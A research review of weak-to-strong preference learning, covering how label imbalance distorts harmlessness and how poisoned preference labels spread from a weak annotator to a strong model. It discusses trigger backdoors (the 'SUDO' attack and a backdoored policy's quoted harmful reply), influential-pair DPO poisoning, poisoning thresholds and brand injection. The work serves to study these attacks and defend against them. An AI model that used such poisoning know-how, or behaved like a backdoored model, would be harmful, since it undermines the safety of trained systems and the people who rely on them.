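A human-labelled set can mislead the annotator even when every label in it is correct. HH-RLHF, for example, combines harmlessness labels with helpfulness labels, and any set drawn from it mixes the two in some proportion. The annotator applies what it learned from that mixture to every pair in the pool.

### Changing the mix of harmless and helpful labels

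Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B annotators on three mixtures of HH-RLHF, in which 50%, 80% or 20% of the pairs came from the harmlessness part and the rest from the helpfulness part. Each annotator labelled the same pool, which was half harmlessness pairs and half helpfulness pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B trained on those labels. The table gives the strong model's GRA on each kind of test prompt, with the change from the even mixture in brackets.

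| Test prompts and method | 20% harmless, 80% helpful labels | Even mixture | 80% harmless, 20% helpful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, CW-DPO | 56.1 (−4.4) | 60.5 | 61.6 (+1.1) |
| Harmlessness, WS-DPO | 52.2 (−4.9) | 57.1 | 59.3 (+2.2) |
| Helpfulness, CW-DPO | 67.1 (+3.5) | 63.6 | 60.5 (−3.1) |
| Helpfulness, WS-DPO | 62.4 (+3.5) | 58.9 | 54.8 (−4.1) |

All eight changes go in the expected direction. With more labels of one kind, the strong model does better on that criterion and worse on the other. The lowest figure, 52.2, shows that preference training hardly improved harmlessness, since 50 means no improvement.

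If the two criteria count equally, the skewed mixtures lower the average score by only 0.5 to 1 point under either method, so a developer who tracked only that average could miss a fall of almost five points in harmlessness.

Some of the damage may come from a shortage of examples. In a human-labelled set of the usual 21,000 pairs, a 20% share is about 4,200 pairs. When Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-125M on 10% of the harmlessness data, about 3,600 pairs, it matched the human label 62.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% when they used 30% of the data. The imbalance experiment cannot separate the effect of this shortage from that of a conflict between the criteria, because each extra helpfulness pair replaces a harmlessness pair. Adding helpfulness pairs while keeping the harmlessness pairs fixed would separate the two effects.

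There are also signs that the two kinds of preference conflict. OPT-125M matched 67.2% of labels when trained on harmlessness alone and 65.3% when trained on helpfulness alone, but only 61.9% when trained on both, even though it had about twice as many pairs. The drop was smaller for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the annotator in the imbalance experiment, which matched 63.2% after training on both, compared with an average of 64.2% after training on each separately.

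### Whether WS-DPO is more sensitive to imbalance

The figures give little support to Afzali and colleagues' conclusion that WS-DPO is substantially more sensitive to imbalance than CW-DPO. The four changes average 3.7 points in size for WS-DPO and 3.0 for CW-DPO. The methods differ by at most 1.1 points on any one change, and they do not differ on the gain in helpfulness.

Chance could easily produce gaps of this size. The harmlessness test set has 1,927 prompts and the helpfulness set has 1,878. If the experiment used all of them, a GRA near 60 has a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of prompts alone. A change between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a difference between two changes has one of about 2.2. Some of this error cancels if every model answers the same prompts, but each figure also comes from a single training run, which adds more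 variation. In the paper's main experiments, scores on thirds of the HH-RLHF test set varied more than twice as much as this calculation predicts.

The evidence for an effect of the imbalance itself is stronger. Moving from the 80/20 mixture to 20/80 shifts each score by 5.5 to 7.6 points, in the same direction under both methods. CW-DPO also scores higher in all six comparisons, by 2.3 to 5.7 points, though it uses the better annotator as well as the weights.

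Weighting each preference pair by the weak model's confidence could in principle reduce sensitivity to an imbalance in the human labels, if a weak model trained on few harmlessness labels were unsure about harmlessness pairs. The weights would not help where the weak model confidently applies the wrong criterion.

### Why one score cannot serve two conflicting criteria

A person judging two replies for helpfulness may choose the one that a person judging harmlessness would reject. The weak model trained on these labels receives the prompt and the replies, but not the criterion. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call information hidden context when it affects the label but is not available to the model that learns from the label.

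Suppose that, for a group of dangerous requests, a refusal wins 90% of comparisons when people judge harmlessness and 20% when they judge helpfulness. If a share $h$ of the labels on these requests concerns harmlessness, and the annotator cannot tell which ones, the refusal's overall win rate is

$$p = 0.9\,h + 0.2\,(1-h)$$

With equal shares, $p$ is 0.55, so the annotator narrowly prefers the refusal. At $h = 0.8$, $p$ is 0.76. At $h = 0.2$, $p$ is 0.34, so the annotator prefers the dangerous answer, with a confidence weight of 0.32. The preference reverses when $h$ falls below about 43%, even though no label is wrong.

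Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that a Bradley–Terry scorer trained on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses ranks each response $a$ by $\text{BC}(a)$. This is the probability that $a$ wins a comparison, averaged over all the responses it might face and over the hidden context. Ranking by $\text{BC}$ is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it.

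Like a vote, the rule counts how often a response wins and takes little account of how much is at stake for each user. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives college admissions advice to American students, mostly from high-income families. Most of these users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and information about the grant has a value of −1 to each of them, because it wastes their time, and 10 to each of the other users. The average value is then $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But responses that mention it lose 80% of their comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

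The same could happen to harmlessness if few of the labels concern it, no matter how serious the harm is. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

Hidden context does not always distort the ranking. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every response's value, the scorer still ranks responses by average value under mild conditions, which is consistent with the tolerance for random label noise. A labeller under a Borda count can also gain by misreporting a preference, and the imbalance would then resemble poisoning.

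Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on HH-RLHF. They trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, on the harmlessness labels and on both together. They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Matched people on helpfulness |
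|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |

The 20/80 and 80/20 mixtures approach the extremes in the top and bottom rows. A model trained only on harmlessness labels was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both was a compromise, and it preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time.

A developer may be able to detect such a mixture without knowing who used which criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained scorers that give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. In one version, the text of the response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. In another version, ranking responses by the low end of their range reduced the share of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4%,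 while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

In practice, the prompt is often a clue to the criterion. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the general problem with the example of medical experts, who ask more technical questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers, so the type of prompt is correlated with the type of judge. HH-RLHF has a similar correlation, because the people who judged harmlessness had written prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. An annotator can learn to judge harmlessness on provocative prompts and helpfulness on ordinary ones.

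That works less well when a dangerous request is worded innocently. One of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's conditions for reliable generalisation is that the data contain every combination of the features that affect people's choices. A dataset with few harmlessness labels will contain even fewer for unusual kinds of dangerous requests.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a more extreme imbalance, though without a weak annotator. One preference had ten times as much data as the others. When a reward learned from these preferences dominated a combined reward, the system stayed safe on every task but did well only on tasks that suited the majority preference. Average normalised reward fell by less than 0.02 with the paper's own method and by at least 0.1 with the combined reward, so imbalance need not always cause the larger loss.

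### When the annotator's labels and the pool have different mixtures

Afzali and colleagues kept the pool at 50/50, but a real pool can be skewed as well. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* analyses both mixtures together, in a linear model with a weak teacher and a strong student. Its running example is telling cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in pastures and most of the camels in deserts, and the minority group is the animals with an unusual background.

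Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority's share of the teacher's labelled data, $\eta_u$ its share of the pool and $\eta_t$ its share of the test data. Both models could represent the correct rule exactly, so all their errors come from random noise in a limited number of labels. When the labelled set and the pool are both large, and the pool is much the larger, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{teacher's risk} = K\Big[\,p_T + (\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2\,\|a\|^2\Big]$$

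$$\text{student's risk} \approx K\Big[\,p_{TS} + \big\|(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)\,a + (\eta_t - \eta_u)\,b\big\|^2\Big]$$

The factor $K$ is the variance of the label noise times the number of relevant features per labelled example. The vector $a$ measures how far apart the two groups lie in the teacher's features, in units of the spread within a group. The vector $b$ is the part of the student's separation of the groups that overlaps with the teacher's features. $p_T$ is one plus the number of group-related features the teacher uses. $p_{TS}$ is one plus a measure of how many of those features the student shares, so $p_{TS}$ is never larger than $p_T$.

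One part of the teacher's risk comes from noise alone, and the other grows with the squared difference between its training mixture and the test mixture. The student has a smaller noise part because it drops the teacher's errors that depend on features the two models do not share. But any difference between the teacher's training mixture and the pool's also adds to the student's risk.

If the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, then $b = 0$, $p_{TS} = 1$, and the student's risk is $K[1 + (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2\|a\|^2]$. Its gain over the teacher therefore shrinks as the squared gap between the two shares grows. This happens because a student that lacks the teacher's group features can only learn the teacher's answers averaged over the pool. When the pool has the same mixture as the teacher's training data, that average falls where the teacher is most accurate, just as a line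 fitted to points is most certain near the average of the data.

The paper gives an example in which the minority share is 0.4 for the teacher and 0.1 for the pool, and the test data are balanced. Relative to the teacher's risk, the student's smaller noise term lowers its risk by $p_T - 1$, while the group shares raise it by $(0.3^2 - 0.1^2)\|a\|^2 = 0.08\,\|a\|^2$. The student therefore does worse than its teacher whenever $\|a\|^2$ exceeds $12.5\,(p_T - 1)$, and a larger pool does not help. With $p_T = 2$, this happens when the groups are more than about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The table uses $p_T = 2$ and $\|a\|^2 = 20$, with risks in units of $K$.

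| Minority share of the pool | Teacher's risk | Student's risk | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, same as the teacher | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5, balanced | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.6 |

A skewed pool does not by itself raise the student's risk. If the teacher's share were also 0.1, the student's risk would return to 1.0, although the teacher's would rise to 5.2.

### The same effect in image classification

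The researchers then tested the prediction on four image datasets. In three, the background usually matches the object, as with water birds over water or cats indoors, and in the fourth, age correlates with gender. Minority images, which break these patterns, made up 0 to 5% of the original training data. The researchers paired five pretrained vision models as teachers and students in ten combinations and trained only their final classification layers.

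When the teacher's data was balanced, a larger minority share in the pool raised the student's gain in average accuracy in 36 of 40 cases (ten pairings on each of four datasets). This result agrees with the theory, but we would also see it if balanced data were simply better.

The tests with a skewed teacher separate the two explanations. With an equally skewed pool, students on average outperformed their teachers on all four datasets. Balancing the pool while leaving the teacher as it was lowered the gain in 32 of 40 cases. On the three datasets with clearly defined groups, it also lowered the gain for the worst-served group in 22 of 30 cases, although the pool now contained many more images from the minority. The teacher and the test images stayed the same, so a lower gain here means a less accurate student. (The paper proposes a retraining step for such mismatches.)

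### What carries over to preference data

The image results suggest that using a balanced pool to compensate for skewed human labels could fail, or even do harm, because the annotator would then label many pairs of the kind it was trained on least. The skewed conditions in Afzali and colleagues' experiment had this mismatch between annotator and pool, with a minority share of 0.2 for the annotator and 0.5 for the pool. The researchers did not try a pool with the annotator's mixture, so it is unknown whether that would have given a better strong model.

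However, the theory describes a milder problem than conflicting criteria. It assumes that one rule is correct for both groups; for example, a cow should be labelled a cow on any background. The errors it describes come from noisy labels and disappear as the labelled set grows. In HH-RLHF, people judge by helpfulness in one part of the data and by harmlessness in the other, so a single score remains a compromise however many labels there are. The theory therefore fits a dataset with too many questions about cooking and too few about law better than it fits HH-RLHF.

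The theory also predicts that if the pool is balanced and the features are unrelated, the student will be equally accurate on both groups, even if its teacher was skewed. In Afzali and colleagues' experiment, skewed labels raised one score and lowered the other. The theory allows for this result when the teacher and student represent the groups in similar ways, which is plausible for two Qwen models of different sizes. A conflict between the criteria would explain the result just as well.

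The experiments behind the theory used images and a classification layer on top of fixed features. They did not use language models, DPO or preference pairs.

### Skewed examples in a judge's prompt

Instead of training an annotator, some developers put a few worked examples in the prompt of an existing language model, and these examples can be unbalanced too. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. They put four examples in the prompt and varied how many of them showed an accepted answer. The model judged the same 200 answers from each of two datasets every time. Two people also judged every answer, and another language model settled their disagreements. The table gives the percentage of answers accepted.

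| Examples that ended in acceptance | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 of 4 (two sets of examples) | 55.5 and 55.0 | 61.5 and 66.0 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| Human consensus | 56.5 | 63.5 |

Giving the judge mostly accepting examples raised its acceptance rate to 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human rate. An equal skew towards rejecting examples left it within 1.5 points of the human rate. On NExT-QA, the judge with mostly accepting examples wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7.

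Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards accepting answers, so examples of acceptance add to that lean, while examples of rejection must first overcome it. Their results give this explanation limited support, since with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases. They did not record the judge's probabilities for "yes" and "no", which would have tested the explanation directly.

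The evidence for the asymmetry is also thin, since it comes from one skewed set of examples in each direction. The accepting set also had a different mix of question types, though Ahmad and colleagues give reasons to think this mattered little. When they used a single example at a time, accepting examples again led to higher acceptance rates than rejecting ones, by 5.1 and 7.4 points.

On NExT-QA, with mostly rejecting examples, the judge's acceptance rate came within 1.5 points of the human rate, but the judge still disagreed with people on 63 of the 200 answers. The rates were close because the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancelled out.

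Ahmad and colleagues did not test judges that choose between two responses, as the annotator in this pipeline does. Such a judge has no "accept" option to favour, but it might learn other patterns in its examples, such as the longer response winning three times out of four.

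## What poisoned human labels did to the strong model

Every human label in the imbalance experiment was genuine. In a separate test, Afzali and colleagues reversed labels on purpose to see whether an attacker who corrupts the small human-labelled set can make the strong model more harmful. This seems to be the only published test that measures how deliberate poisoning passes through both models. The strong model's harmlessness scores fell as the researchers reversed more labels, but the experiment lacks several comparisons that would show how harmful the model became.

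### Reversed harmlessness labels among correct helpfulness labels

In the experiment's scenario, a developer who wants a helpful model collects helpfulness labels, and an attacker adds pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF with the harmful reply marked as better. The annotator, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trains on this mixture and then labels a pool that contains both kinds of pair. Qwen2.5-7B trains on those labels. Afzali and colleagues ran this at poisoning ratios of 5, 10, 15 and 20%, with WS-DPO and with CW-DPO, and scored the strong models on harmlessness prompts.

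The paper does not define the ratio or give the size of the poisoned set. If the ratio is the share of poisoned labels in the human-labelled set, and the paper's usual 30% split supplies the correct labels, the annotator is trained on about 10,500 correct helpfulness labels, plus about 550 reversed harmlessness labels at the lowest ratio and 2,600 at the highest. The pool includes a random 30% of the unlabelled harmlessness pairs. Under the same split, it would contain about 7,500 harmlessness pairs and 24,400 helpfulness pairs, so harmlessness pairs would make up just under a quarter of it.

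As described, the set contains no correct harmlessness labels, so close to 100% of the harmlessness pairs are flipped at every ratio, and only the number of reversed examples changes. With unlimited data, an annotator that can recognise the category would fully learn the reversed preference even at 5%, but with a few hundred examples it learns only part of it. Annotators trained on correct harmlessness labels learned more as the number of pairs grew, and annotators trained on reversed labels should learn the opposite preference at a similar pace.

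A developer who had also collected ordinary harmlessness labels would be much better protected. Suppose the human-labelled set held the usual 10,800 harmlessness pairs, with the safe reply winning 90% of them, and an attacker added 2,600 pairs in which the harmful reply always won. The safe reply would still win about 72% of the 13,400 pairs, so the annotator would still favour it, but with less confidence.

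According to a reader's comment on *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a LessWrong post, clean data counteract a poison only if they bear on the same behaviour, which may be why some attacks depend on the poison's share of the data and others on its absolute amount. Correct helpfulness labels on cooking or travel teach a model little about whether to explain how to rob a bank, so they counteract the poison only weakly. The experiment is close to a worst case for the developer, and its ratios do not apply to a human-labelled set that already covers harmlessness well.

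### Whether the reversed labels were clear cases

The strength of the attack depends on which pairs Afzali and colleagues reversed, and their description is hard to follow. They write that they chose examples where "the reward model strongly prefers the harmful response" over the harmless one, and then flipped the labels. They call the harmful response $y_w$, their usual symbol for the winner of a pair. If that description is literally correct, flipping the labels would make the harmless response the winner and would not poison the data.

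Perhaps the human label favoured the safe reply, the reward model scored the other reply much higher, and flipping the label made it match the reward model. That would be an odd way to poison a dataset, because Wang and colleagues' test with GPT-4 suggested that a confident reward model is often right when it contradicts a human label. Many of the reversed labels could then be corrections.

The sentence may instead contain a mistake, meaning that the reward model strongly preferred the *harmless* response. In that case, the attackers reversed the labels on the pairs where a safe reply most clearly beat a dangerous one. A small model can learn most easily from such pairs because the two replies differ visibly.

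The results fit the second reading better. If the reversed labels had matched the preferences of a good reward model, adding more of them probably wouldn't have lowered the strong model's score from another good reward model. But Afzali and colleagues do not say which reward model they used to select the pairs, what counted as a large gap, or what the selected pairs looked like. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether the 550 reversals at the 5% level were blatant or debatable.

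### Harmlessness scores at four poisoning ratios

The table gives the strong model's GRA on harmlessness test prompts, in per cent.

| Poisoning ratio | CW-DPO | WS-DPO | CW-DPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69.3 | 70.1 | −0.8 |
| 10% | 67.1 | 66.0 | +1.1 |
| 15% | 65.7 | 64.7 | +1.0 |
| 20% | 65.1 | 62.2 | +2.9 |

Between the lowest and highest ratios, CW-DPO loses 4.2 points and WS-DPO loses 7.9, and both methods' scores fall at every step. If the ratio had no effect, one method's four scores would come out in strictly descending order by chance one time in 24. Both methods' scores would do so one time in 576, if the two were independent. So the downward trend is probably real, even though each score appears to come from a single training run.

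The size of the decline is less certain. As in the imbalance experiment, the choice of prompts alone gives a difference between two scores a standard error of about 1.5 points. The WS-DPO decline is five times that, and the CW-DPO decline almost three times. But the spread across test subsets in the main experiments suggests that the true standard error may be twice as large. In that case, the WS-DPO decline is about 2.5 standard errors and the CW-DPO decline only about 1.4.

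There is no sign of a threshold below which poison is harmless. Each doubling of the poisoning ratio lowers the score by about the same amount. CW-DPO loses 2.2 points from 5 to 10% and 2.0 from 10 to 20%, while WS-DPO loses 4.1 and 3.8. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark of poisoning attacks on preference data, reports a similar pattern, a log-linear relation between the poisoned share and its effect. If this pattern continued below 5%, the first few hundred reversed labels would each do more damage than later ones. But a straight line also fits the four measurements to within a point, and the two curves diverge below 5%, where there are no data.

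Extrapolating in either direction is risky anyway. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to misbehave towards users named Michael wrote number sequences for another model to train on. The second model learned the same misbehaviour even when these sequences were mixed with clean ones, and diluting the poisoned data could strengthen the effect. That attack works quite differently from reversed preference labels, but it is a reason not to assume that harm rises with the share of poisoned data.

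### The annotator's labels on harmlessness pairs

Afzali and colleagues also counted how often the poisoned annotator contradicted the hidden human labels on the pool's harmlessness pairs. They trained annotators with three random seeds at each poisoning ratio and found that the disagreement rate rose with the ratio, as the annotator increasingly preferred harmful responses. This is the best evidence that the poisoning harmed the strong model through the annotator's labels, because a fall in the strong model's score alone could have had another cause, such as fewer helpfulness labels in the mixture.

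The level of disagreement matters as well as the trend, because above 50% the strong model gets more wrong harmlessness labels than right ones. The paper's text reports only the trend, but other results allow a rough guess at the level. Before any poisoning, this annotator has seen only helpfulness labels, and the helpfulness-only reward model of Siththaranjan and colleagues did no better than chance at picking the safe response, which suggests that disagreement starts near 50%. Qwen2.5-0.5B matches about 65% of harmlessness labels after training on correct ones, so it should contradict about 65% after training only on the same labels reversed. At the highest ratio, the annotator gets a quarter as many reversed labels, along with a large helpfulness set, so disagreement nearer 60% seems plausible, though reversing only clear cases could raise it.

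If that guess is about right, the annotator's harmlessness labels were already useless before the attack, and the attack made them misleading. The change would be easy to miss in the pool as a whole, because a ten-point rise in disagreement on a quarter of the pool raises the overall rate by only about two and a half points, less than the difference between some of the paper's annotators.

### Whether confidence weighting protected the strong model

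At 5% poisoning, WS-DPO scores higher than CW-DPO. From 10% upwards, CW-DPO scores higher, and its lead is largest at 20%. Afzali and colleagues describe the decline under WS-DPO as noticeably larger, which matches the table. But the two declines differ by 3.7 points, with a standard error of at least 2.1, so chance could fairly easily have produced a good part of the difference.

Even if the difference is real, the weights may not be the cause, because the two methods use different annotators, as in the other experiments. The WS-DPO annotator learns much less from correct labels than CW-DPO's scorer does, so it should also learn less from reversed labels and pass on less of their effect. This makes it harder to explain why the strong model trained on the WS-DPO annotator's labels declined more.

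Confidence weighting is one possible explanation. An annotator trained on a few hundred reversed examples and no correct ones may lean towards the harmful reply without being sure of it, and only CW-DPO gives such uncertain labels less weight. If so, the protection should fade as poisoning increases and the annotator becomes confident in its wrong preference. But the lead grew from −0.8 to 2.9 points, so either the annotator was still unsure at 20% poisoning or the lead had another cause.

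Afzali and colleagues do not report the average weight on wrong harmlessness labels at each ratio, which would largely settle this. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) uses confidence statistics similarly to find failures that overall accuracy does not reveal. Its results suggest that the structure of the weak model's uncertainty affects where the failures occur. A simpler check would be to train a second strong model on the poisoned scorer's labels without weights. Any difference between the two models would then come from the weighting.

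### How the starting model can hide the damage

The table has no row for 0% poisoning, so it shows how the score changes from 5% to 20% but not how much the first 5% lowered it. The imbalance experiment is a poor substitute for the missing row, although it used the same two models and also reports GRA on harmlessness prompts. Even the runs at 20% poisoning scored higher on harmlessness than every run in that experiment, including those trained on a mixture with 80% correct harmlessness labels.

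The two experiments used different pools, perhaps different amounts of data, and probably different starting models. Any of these differences could move the score by several points, so the comparison doesn't show that poisoning improves harmlessness. Other comparisons between the paper's experiments are just as odd. In the filtering experiment, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.1 on harmlessness prompts after training directly on correct human harmlessness labels, the same score that CW-DPO reaches here with 20% poisoning.

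The starting model is the most suspect, because GRA measures only improvement over it. If the fine-tuning used the responses the poisoned annotator chose, the starting model had already learned to imitate some harmful replies, which made it easier to beat.

A simplified judge makes the effect visible. Suppose every answer is either safe or harmful, and the judge always prefers a safe answer to a harmful one and picks at random between two of the same kind. Let $s$ be the share of prompts that the starting model answers safely and $a$ the share that the aligned model answers safely, with the two models' answers independent. Then

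$$\text{GRA} = a(1-s) + \tfrac12\big[as + (1-a)(1-s)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(a-s)$$

Only the difference between $a$ and $s$ counts.

| Illustrative case | Starting model safe | Aligned model safe | GRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good starting model | 80% | 90% | 55 |
| Poor starting model | 40% | 70% | 65 |

The aligned model in the second row gives harmful answers three times as often as the one in the first row, and its GRA is ten points higher.

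Under the same simplification, the drop from 70.1 to 62.2 for WS-DPO means that the improvement from preference training shrank from about 40 percentage points to 24. For CW-DPO, it shrank from 39 to 30. If the starting model also became less safe as the ratio rose, which is likely if it imitated the annotator's choices, the final model lost more than these amounts and the table understates the damage. This problem does not arise if all the runs shared one starting model, but the paper does not say whether they did.

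All eight scores are above 50, so the judge usually preferred the model's answers after preference training, even at 20% poisoning. This does not mean that the training made the model safer. About three quarters of the pool is helpfulness pairs with uncorrupted supervision, and learning from them may make answers clearer and more relevant on every kind of prompt, which a real judge also rewards. A model could plausibly score well over 50 by writing better answers overall, even if it refused fewer dangerous requests.

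Afzali and colleagues conclude that more poisoning makes the strong model behave more harmfully. The direction is probably right, but a decline in relative scores doesn't establish how often the model helped with a crime, or whether it did so more often than before any training. Counting the harmful answers, with people or a safety classifier, would have given an absolute figure, which GRA cannot provide.

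The published figures also omit the poisoned models' scores on helpfulness prompts, although helpfulness was the developer's stated objective. It is therefore unclear whether the attack spoiled helpfulness, which would soon draw attention, or left it intact. An attack that left it intact would be considerably more dangerous because it could pass an ordinary quality check.

### Controls and later tests

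Two more runs would make the results much easier to interpret. One would train the annotator on the helpfulness labels alone, which gives the missing 0% row. The other would add the same harmlessness pairs with their correct labels. Comparing these two runs would show how much harmlessness the annotator learns from correctly labeled pairs, and comparing the second with the poisoned run would isolate the effect of reversing the labels. A run with the same number of labels reversed at random would also be useful, because Afzali and colleagues write that their method remains stable under mild imbalance or noise, but they tested no random noise in either experiment on faulty labels.

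A later paper, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), tests weak-to-strong reward models on kinds of preference that differ from their training data, including helpfulness and harmlessness. It compares each student with strong models trained on correct labels, which separates the loss due to the change of criterion from the extra loss due to a weak teacher. The poisoning experiment needs the same separation, because its annotator had to judge harmlessness without seeing a correct example of it.

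Nobody appears to have published a replication of the poisoning test. In September 2026, the project page of Afzali and colleagues still listed the code as coming soon, so anyone who wants to reproduce the 0% row has to rebuild the experiment from the paper. The paper is unclear about how they chose which labels to reverse.

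## Whether errors shrink or grow between the judge and the trained model

In Afzali and colleagues' poisoning test, the annotator disagreed with people more often as the poisoned share rose, and the strong model's harmlessness score fell. The annotator's disagreement is measured as a share of labels and the strong model's harmlessness as a win rate against a starting model, so we can't tell from them whether the error shrank or grew between the two models. Other researchers have measured both models in related settings, usually ones where a judge scores answers that the trained model writes itself, or a teacher writes text for a student to imitate. Errors shrank in some of these studies and grew in others.

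### A reward model that learns the poison before the policy does

The clearest case of an error shrinking comes from reinforcement learning. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to create a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally until a secret word (the trigger) appears in the prompt. They took the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has about 42,500 pairs, added the word "SUDO" to some of the prompts and reversed the labels on those pairs. They trained a Llama-2 reward model with 7 billion parameters on this data, then used it to train language models (called policies in this setting) of 7 and 13 billion parameters with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF.

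The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the reward model scored the safe reply higher. If the model's preference reversed on every pair, the percentage with the trigger would fall from 73.3 to 26.7.

| Poisoned share | Without the trigger | With the trigger | Progress towards full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1 | 73.3 | – |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 66% |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 75% |
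| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 92% |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 97% |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 99% |

At 4%, the reward model had almost completely reversed its preference, yet policies of both sizes still gave safe answers to prompts containing the trigger. The backdoor appeared in the policies only at 5%. On a triggered prompt about whether to run over a person blocking the car, the smaller policy's answer was "Please don't do this" at 4% and "Run them over!" at 10%.

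Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists this poison because it already tolerates noisy human labels. It may also matter that the trigger rarely appeared in the policy's training prompts. These were reused from the reward model's training, so at 4% poisoning only one prompt in 25 contained the trigger. The policy also had to write a harmful answer by itself before the reward model could reward it. With a second pass over the prompts, 3% poisoning was enough to create a backdoor. A rate of 3% was also enough when all the poisoned prompts concerned murder, although the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics. Exposure can't be the whole explanation, because two passes at 3% included more triggered prompts than one pass at 5% but produced a weaker backdoor.

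The weak-to-strong pipeline offers less of this protection. Its pool already contains both replies, so the strong model does not have to generate the harmful one. If the annotator has learned to prefer harmful replies even without a trigger, the strong model can learn that preference from every dangerous request in the pool.

### Poisoned labels that reach DPO directly

If the reward model had kept most of the poison's effect from reaching the language model, a language model trained directly on the poisoned labels should need much less poison to be affected as strongly. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty et al., 2024) tests this with DPO on the same part of HH-RLHF, also with a trigger. The poisoned pairs were chosen either at random or for having the most influence on training. The table shows how much more harmful an unpoisoned reward model rated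 Llama-2 7B's answers when the trigger was present, after five passes over the data.

| Poisoned share | Random pairs | Most influential pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 |

When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, DPO needed about 4 to 5% poison, roughly the same as PPO, which uses a reward model. The threshold in the PPO experiment is therefore weak evidence that errors are filtered out between the judge and the policy. The two experiments also differ in the number of passes and in how the models learn, so the similar percentages could be partly a coincidence.

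Choosing influential pairs lowered the requirement to about 0.5%. To find them, however, the attacker first has to train a clean copy of the model, and Pathmanathan and colleagues report that the influential pairs differ from model to model. An attacker in the weak-to-strong pipeline corrupts the annotator's training data and cannot directly choose which of the strong model's labels are wrong, so this method would be hard to use against the strong model. Rando and Tramèr also tried a selective attack, reversing the pairs with the widest gap between the safe and the harmful reply, but their reward models learned the backdoor about as well from random pairs.

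Attacks without a trigger needed far more reversed labels. On Mistral 7B, reversing the most influential 25% of labels had about the same effect as reversing a random 50%. Ordinary harmful requests also appear in thousands of correctly labelled pairs, which the reversed labels have to outweigh. DPO was also more vulnerable with more passes over the data and with a lower β, which lets the model move further from its starting point. Most of these experiments used a β of 0.1. Afzali and colleagues used 0.5, so their weak-to-strong pipeline should be somewhat less sensitive.

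*PoisonBench* shows that the effect of poisoned preference data depends heavily on the model. One of its tests used 3% of the HH-RLHF pairs to teach 21 models to mention a brand or a political topic whenever the prompt ended with a stock question. Averaged over four topics, the share of triggered answers with the planted mention rose by between 0.7 points (Yi-1.5-9B) and 81.9 points (Qwen1.5-14B). In the Qwen2.5 family, which Afzali and colleagues used in their poisoning test, it rose by 8 points with half a billion parameters, 31 with 7 billion and 78 with 14 billion. In Llama-2 it rose less in the larger model, by 67 points with 7 billion parameters and 12 with 13 billion. A small Qwen annotator might therefore fail to learn some planted rules that a large Qwen model would learn readily, and a rule it does learn could affect the strong model more than it affected the annotator.

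In *PoisonBench*, the logarithm of the mention rate rises linearly with the poisoned share, so the mention rate itself rises faster as the share grows. For Llama-3-8B and the brand Tesla, the fitted curve gives a mention rate of 0.3% at 1% poison, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The sharp rise between 3 and 5% resembles the threshold in the two backdoor studies. Afzali and colleagues' scores show no such acceleration. The choice of loss mattered less than the choice of model. On Llama-2 7B, a backdoor against helpfulness lowered the score by 37.2 points with DPO and 29.5 with IPO, although the IPO-trained model's answers also changed more when the trigger was absent.

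### The number of poisoned pairs in theory

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* derives how many pairs an attacker must add to turn a model into a chosen target. It uses simple models, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the policy is log-linear. With no clean data, and leaving out rounding and the attacker's tolerance for a near miss, the numbers are

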